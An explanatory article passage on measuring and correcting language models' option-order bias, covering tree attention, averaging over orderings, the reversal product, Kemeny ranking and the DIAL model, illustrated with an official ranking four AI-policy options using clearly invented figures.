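With tree attention, the model processes each option using only the question and that option's own words, so earlier options can't affect later ones. Every option also gets the same position numbers, as if it came directly after the question. The model then processes a final token using the question and all the options, and uses that token to give each option a probability. Because nothing in this process records the options' order, reordering them can't change the result.

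The table shows that this removed the accuracy drop. Average accuracy was unchanged when the method was used during training, and fell by 1.1 points when it was added to the finished baseline. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which isolating the options tended to reduce accuracy. Liu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on what context is still available when each option is encoded. When they isolated each option from the question as well as from the other options, accuracy fell by 7.4 points. On questions of the form "which of these is not ...", it was 44.4%, compared with 68.0% for the baseline.

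In the version without retraining, the same trained model's output stopped depending on order once the options could no longer attend to each other and shared the same position numbers. This confirms that the order effect comes from attention between options, differences in their position numbers, or both. It doesn't show which, because tree attention removes both at once.

A model that ignores option order can still be less accurate than one that doesn't. Liu and colleagues also trained a tree-attention model with 4 billion parameters, which averaged 74.3% accuracy under every ordering. A released model of similar size, d3-mini, averaged 78.9% but was right under every tested ordering on only 72.7% of questions. Someone who asks once, with the options in an arbitrary order, is more likely to get a correct answer from d3-mini.

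The official probably can't use tree attention, because it requires access to the model's internal workings, which the providers of leading commercial models don't offer. The researchers tested it only on small models that pick from a list, so its effect on a model that reasons at length and writes a policy memo is unknown.

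## Averaging over orderings

*Averaging over orderings* means asking a model the same question with the options in several orders and combining its answers. It takes more calls than a correction that uses a single ordering, but it works with models that return only text and doesn't require measuring the model's bias first. If the bias has a simple form, averaging removes it completely.

### Why the bonuses cancel

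Suppose the model gives each option a log score made up of the option's own value, v, and a bonus, b, for the line it is on:

log score of option i on line r = vᵢ + bᵣ

In a balanced set of K orderings, where each option appears on each line once, the option's scores add up to

K × vᵢ + (b₁ + b₂ + … + b_K)

The sum in brackets is the same for every option, so the option with the highest total is the one with the highest value. Models return probabilities instead of raw scores, but the result still holds because rescaling the scores to add up to 1 multiplies every option's score in an ordering by the same factor.

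The hypothetical model that gave the official and her colleague different advice fits this pattern. The table shows its probabilities for all four rotations of licensing (L), incident reporting (R), strict liability (S) and voluntary commitments (V). The official's list is in the first row and her colleague's is in the last.

| Ordering | L | R | S | V | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
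| LRSV | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.07 | Licensing |
| VLRS | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.08 | Incident reporting |
| SVLR | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.06 | Incident reporting |
| RSVL | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.06 | Incident reporting |
| Converted average of the logarithms | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.07 | Incident reporting |

The last row gives incident reporting 1.15 times the probability of licensing, which is this model's preference on content alone.

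Averaging over orderings works even if the position bonuses differ from one question to the next, because they cancel within each question. PriDe instead subtracts the same average preference from every question. Averaging also removes a preference for the letter A, because A always labels the first line of an ordinary list and its bonus is part of that line's bonus.

### Where the cancellation fails

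The bonuses no longer cancel if they depend on which option receives them. Suppose the invented model also doubles licensing's weight whenever licensing is on the top line, but doesn't do this for the other policies. Over four rotations, this happens once, which multiplies licensing's average weight by the fourth root of 2, or about 1.19. That is more than incident reporting's lead of 1.15, so licensing wins.

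The quality effect that Yin and colleagues found may not be an example of this. The models they tested tended to favour the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones, but the options in each pair were of similar quality, so both could have received the same bonus. The bonuses could differ in a shortlist that mixes strong and weak policies.

Effects of neighbouring options can also remain after averaging, especially under rotations. If a model marks down whichever policy comes directly after licensing, the neighbour-balanced set spreads the penalty evenly over the other three policies, but licensing never receives the penalty because it can't come after itself.

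Averaging over orderings doesn't remove biases that move with the option, such as a preference for longer descriptions. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) explains why more data can't fix this. In its model of paired comparisons, a judge's choice depends on the quality of each answer, their order, and a bias towards some feature such as elaborate wording. Raising the estimated quality of every elaborate answer and lowering the estimated bias by the same amount leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so the comparisons can't show how much of an elaborate answer's success is due to its quality. The researchers confirmed this on 48 sets of real comparisons, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

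The order effect doesn't have this problem, because the same two answers can appear in either order. Xu, Zeng and colleagues apply the same idea to wording by writing a terse and an elaborate version of each answer. The official could write both versions of each policy and vary which policies get the longer description.

Averaging can also fail when the tester counts only the model's final choices. If the model always picks the first line, each of the four policies wins one rotation and the vote is tied, even though the model may still have a preference. If the token probabilities are available, averaging their logarithms can recover that preference. Otherwise, the official can raise the temperature and ask several times under each ordering, as Yin and colleagues recommend.

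As with tied ratings, she should report a tied vote or settle it by a rule that ignores the order of her list.

### Reversing the list

Averaging takes the least computation when it uses only one ordering and its reversal. Wei and colleagues multiplied each option's probabilities under the two orders and chose the option with the largest product, a method that Ok and colleagues call the *reversal product*. Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding their logarithms. With GPT-3.5, the method raised accuracy by 2.3 to 4.6 percentage points on six sets of questions, compared with the average of the two orders.

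An ordering and its reversal form a balanced set for two options but not for four, because with four the option at A moves only to D and the option at B only to C. The position preference left after averaging the two orderings therefore depends on the bonus sums A + D and B + C, as the table shows for four possible patterns.

| Pattern | Bonuses for A, B, C, D | A + D | B + C | After reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
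| Steady decline from front to back | 3, 1, −1, −3 | 0 | 0 | Cancels |
| Alternating | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 | 0 | Cancels |
| Outer places over inner ones | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 2 | −2 | Survives |
| First place only | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 2 | −2 | Becomes a preference for the outer places |

Ok and colleagues tested this by adding bonuses to real models' scores on MMLU questions, using known patterns across the answer positions. Bonuses that changed steadily from first to last, or alternated, changed none of the reversal product's answers, but almost all of a preference for the outer positions remained. They also estimated the models' own letter preferences and found that, on four-option questions, the part that reversal can't remove was on average about half the size of the whole preference, measured by standard deviation.

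The official's invented model shows how this can mislead her. It favours the top and bottom lines. Reversing her list puts licensing at the bottom, where it gets a probability of 0.38, against 0.39 for incident reporting. The products are

licensing: 0.41 × 0.38 = 0.156

incident reporting: 0.37 × 0.39 = 0.144

The reversal product ranks licensing first, although the model slightly prefers incident reporting on content. This happens because licensing was either first or last in the list in both orderings. Using the four rotations avoids this mistake but requires two more calls.

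### Votes, probabilities and ranks

There are several ways to combine the answers, and they can give different results. A vote counts how many orderings each policy wins. It needs only the final answers, so it also works for memos once someone has recorded which policy each one recommends. But it treats a win by 0.41 to 0.37 the same as a win by 0.90 to 0.05.

Averaging probabilities keeps that information. Averaging their logarithms exactly removes bonuses of the kind in the formula, but one very low probability can greatly reduce an option's average. If licensing gets 0.5 under three orderings and 0.001 under the fourth, the ordinary average is 0.38, while the average of the logarithms, converted back to a probability, is 0.11. A tester who sees a gap like that should look at the outlying reply before choosing between the two methods.

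If the model ranks all the policies, the tester can average each policy's rank. She can also find the *Kemeny ranking*, which is the ranking that disagrees least with the ones she collected. To do that, she counts the pairs of policies that a candidate ranking puts in a different order from each collected ranking, adds up the counts, and picks the candidate with the lowest total. This is hard for long lists, but four policies have only 24 possible rankings, so a spreadsheet can check them all.

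Suppose the model returns these rankings under the four orderings of a balanced set (all invented):

- L, R, S, V
- L, R, V, S
- R, S, V, L
- S, R, V, L

Licensing wins the vote with two of the four first places. Incident reporting has the best average rank, at 1.75 compared with 2.5 for licensing. The Kemeny method puts incident reporting above strict liability and strict liability above voluntary commitments, but it can't place licensing, because licensing beats each of the others in two rankings and loses to each in two. An official who looked at all three results would learn that licensing tends to come first or last depending on the order, which she couldn't learn from any single winner. She should choose her method before seeing the replies, or she may pick the one that gives the answer she wants.

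Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, introduced the Kemeny method for language models under the name *permutation self-consistency*. They shuffled each list 20 times, had the model rank it each time, and took the central ranking. When the models sorted ten arithmetic expressions by value, Kendall's tau with the correct order rose from 0.64 to 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.84 to 0.90 for GPT-4. On average, five shuffles gave 67% of the improvement from twenty. Raising the temperature didn't help and sometimes made the rankings worse, so the benefit came from varying the order.

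The method was less reliable when the models ranked search results, where it beat the best single run in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Two of the three exceptions came from RankVicuna, a model whose training had already made it less sensitive to order. Tang and colleagues also prove that the central ranking approaches the true one as the number of shuffles grows, if the model always gets at least one pair right and makes its errors at random. A model that consistently underrates incident reporting does not meet that condition, so more shuffles would make its mistake look more certain without correcting it.

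### A pair shown in both orders

Two options allow a more exact calculation. Suppose a model chooses licensing over incident reporting 70% of the time when licensing comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second (both invented). The plain average is 55%. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, instead separate the preference from the order effect on the log-odds scale. In their model, each option has a score s and each judge has an order term b:

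log-odds of choosing i over j = sᵢ − sⱼ + b when i comes first

log-odds of choosing i over j = sᵢ − sⱼ − b when i comes second

For licensing, the log-odds are ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.847 when it comes first and ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.405 when it comes second. Half their sum is the preference and half their difference is the order term:

preference = ½ × (0.847 − 0.405) = 0.221

order term = ½ × (0.847 + 0.405) = 0.626

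Converting 0.221 back into a probability gives about 0.555. This is the *order-free probability*, the estimated chance that the model would choose licensing if the order had no effect.

In this case it barely differs from the plain average. The gap grows when the model is nearly certain in one of the orders, as these invented figures show.

| Chosen when first | Chosen when second | Plain average | Order-free probability |
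|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.555 |
| 98% | 50% | 0.74 | 0.875 |
| 99% | 10% | 0.545 | 0.77 |

Both methods always give the same winner for a single pair, so an official comparing only two policies can use the plain average. The order-free figure matters when she wants to know how strong the preference is, or when she combines all six pairs of her four policies into one ranking. Cai and colleagues point out that plain averages generally don't fit any single set of scores, even if the model's choices follow the formula perfectly.

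Their method can estimate the order term, b, even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose the prompts always list licensing before incident reporting and incident reporting before strict liability. The log-odds of licensing over strict liability equal the difference in value between them plus b. Adding the log-odds of licensing over incident reporting to those of incident reporting over strict liability gives the same difference in value plus 2b, so subtracting the first result from the second leaves b. This works only if the model's preferences are consistent in the way the formula assumes. Showing every pair in both orders is safer and requires only six more prompts from the official.

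Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgements of chatbot replies from 21 models, showing each pair in both orders. For five order-sensitive models, they then kept one display order for 95% of the comparisons. A standard method that ignored order became much worse at predicting which replies people preferred, while DIAL's performance hardly changed on any of the three datasets. DIAL also uses a small number of human judgements to bring its scores closer to people's preferences, because removing the order effect doesn't make a model agree with people.

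Its main limitation for policy choices is that it gives each model a single order term for all pairs. A model that favours the first of two good policies and the second of two poor ones would need at least two terms. Separate calculations for each pair avoid this problem, but each uses fewer replies.

### Steadier answers that are still wrong

Ok and colleagues compared averaging with PriDe on the same questions, using open models and benchmarks with at least three options. They report two kinds of harm. The *accuracy range* is how much a model's accuracy varies when the correct option is always at A, then always at B, and so on. A *rank reversal* occurs when one model scores higher than another under some orderings and lower under others.

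| Method | Accuracy range (points) | Rank reversals (share of model pairs) | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in consistently wrong answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.7 | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reversal product | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe and the reversal product perform about equally well on the accuracy range, but only the reversal product reduced rank reversals, because it stopped 15.9% of questions from flipping and caused another 0.9% to start. PriDe stopped 3.5% and caused another 2.7% to start, since it mostly changes which letters the unstable answers fall on. Using PriDe before the reversal product improved the accuracy range further because PriDe removes some of the preference for outer positions that reversal leaves behind.

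The last column shows that 39% of the questions that stopped flipping under the reversal product settled on a wrong option. Accuracy still rose, because the model had already answered the flipping questions wrong under some orderings. With four orderings, a question that was right under one and becomes wrong under all loses a quarter of a correct answer, while a question that was right under three and becomes right under all gains a quarter.

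For nine out of ten of these errors, the wrong answer after averaging was already the option the model chose most often across the orderings. The model had answered about two in five of these questions wrong under every rotation, moving from one wrong option to another.

An answer key exposes consistently wrong answers to exam questions, but the official has no such key. If the model undervalues incident reporting for some reason unrelated to order, averaging will make it recommend licensing more steadily, and she could easily mistake that steadiness for confidence. A majority vote is the extreme case. Ok and colleagues note that its flip rate is zero by construction, since a vote over a fixed set of orderings returns the same winner however the official arranges her original list. A perfect score is therefore no evidence of good advice, as with a product that sorts the options first.

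### Does averaging work?

Two studies seem to disagree on whether averaging corrects the bias. *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* (Brucks and Toubia, 2025) concludes that averaging over varied prompts eliminates it, while Yin and colleagues write that averaging or randomising the order can't reliably correct it.

Brucks and Toubia showed a model three sets of items, such as three groups of five countries, and asked whether the second or third set was closer to the first. They wrote 32 versions of each question by varying the order of the sets, the order of the labels, the type of label (letters or symbols), the wording ("closer" or "farther") and whether the model had to explain its answer. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 chose the option listed first 63% of the time and chose the option labeled B over the one labeled C 74% of the time.

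Some changes to the prompt reduced one bias and increased another. Replacing the letters with symbols reduced GPT-4's label bias but raised the rate at which it chose the first option from 54% to 73%. Telling GPT-4 that the order and labels were random had almost no effect, while the same statement switched Llama 3.1's preference from the first option to the second. Columbia Business School's press release *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025) overstates the finding by describing the preference for the first option as independent of how the prompt is written.

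To test averaging, Brucks and Toubia took the majority answer over all 32 versions. They had drawn the sets at random, so an unbiased judge should pick the one they called Set 2 about half the time. GPT-4 picked it 50.01% of the time and Llama 3.1 50.06%. With 180 questions, chance would typically move an unbiased result by nearly 4 percentage points, so these figures are consistent with no bias but don't rule out a small one.

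Brucks and Toubia point out that picking Set 2 half the time doesn't show that the majority answer was any good, because a coin would do the same. They therefore ran a version with single words and compared GPT-4's answers with a rough computer measure of how similar the words are. Averaging reduced the bias and also increased accuracy on this measure.

Yin and colleagues asked whether averaging can reveal which option a model prefers. With the paint colours at temperature 0, their models nearly always chose the same position, so averaging the two orders gave each colour half the choices. That even split would be a perfect score on Brucks and Toubia's main measure, but it is a failure by Yin and colleagues' standard because it hid the models' frequent preference for one colour.

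Yin and colleagues' remedy is to sample repeatedly in both orders at temperature 1. This also averages over orderings, with enough random variation for a weak preference to show. Brucks and Toubia used temperature 0, but they also varied the labels, wording and format, which may have had a similar effect by breaking ties that reordering alone would have left.

The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both support using a balanced set of orderings. Yin and colleagues are right that a single random order only changes which option gets the advantage, and that a vote can end in an uninformative tie. Their evidence doesn't show that averaging fails when votes aren't tied. The models in both studies are now old, and neither study included questions about policies.

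### How many orderings to run

Ranking the official's four policies requires at least a balanced set, which has four orderings. Brucks and Toubia also recommend balancing at least the order and the labels when a full set of prompt variations is too much work. The neighbour-balanced set has the same number of orderings as the rotations and is the better choice for a single question.

The result may still depend on which four orderings are used. On models for which they had precise probabilities, Ok and colleagues took the questions that were stable under the rotations and tried other balanced sets of four. On average, 14.6% of these questions flipped under another set without any correction, and 4.6% flipped with the reversal product. Averaging makes answers less sensitive to the choice of orderings, and running all 24, as the official should for an important recommendation, removes the need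 to choose.

If the model returns only text, the official should also sample several replies under each ordering at a temperature above 0. She needs more replies when the policies are closer. Suppose the model's true averages are 0.41 for incident reporting and 0.36 for licensing, as in the invented example. With 72 replies, three for each ordering, the gap between their shares would have a standard error of up to 10 percentage points, twice the size of the gap. Detecting the gap with reasonable confidence could take around 1,200 replies. She could collect that many, but such a weak preference would hardly help someone choose a policy, so she may do better to stop and report a near-tie.

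### What to report

If the official reports only the winning policy, she leaves out most of the test's results. She should also give the number of orderings, the share of them that each policy won, and each policy's average probability or share of sampled replies. She should state how she combined the answers and report refusals and unclear replies separately.

The official needs both the share of orderings each option wins and the average probabilities, because they can give very different impressions. At temperature 0, the invented model recommends incident reporting under 20 of the 24 orderings, but the average probabilities are close, at 0.41 for incident reporting and 0.36 for licensing. A small lead on content wins nearly every ordering if the place bonuses are also small. Licensing wins only the four orderings that list it first and incident reporting second or third, and the official's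 original list was one of them.

She should decide what counts as a near-tie before running the test. One possible rule is that the top two policies are within 10 percentage points on average probability, or that the winner takes fewer than two thirds of the orderings. Under that rule, she might write (with the same invented figures):

We asked the model under all 24 orderings of the four policies. It recommended incident reporting in 20 and licensing in the other 4, all of which listed licensing first. Its average probabilities were 0.41 for incident reporting and 0.36 for licensing. We treat the two as nearly tied.

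The minister can then choose between the two policies on other grounds, such as cost or whether the regulator has enough staff. If the vote is tied because the model always picked the policy in the same position, the report should state that too, since the model's answers are then no help in deciding which policy is better. Yin and colleagues suggest sending cases with such strong order effects to a person for review.
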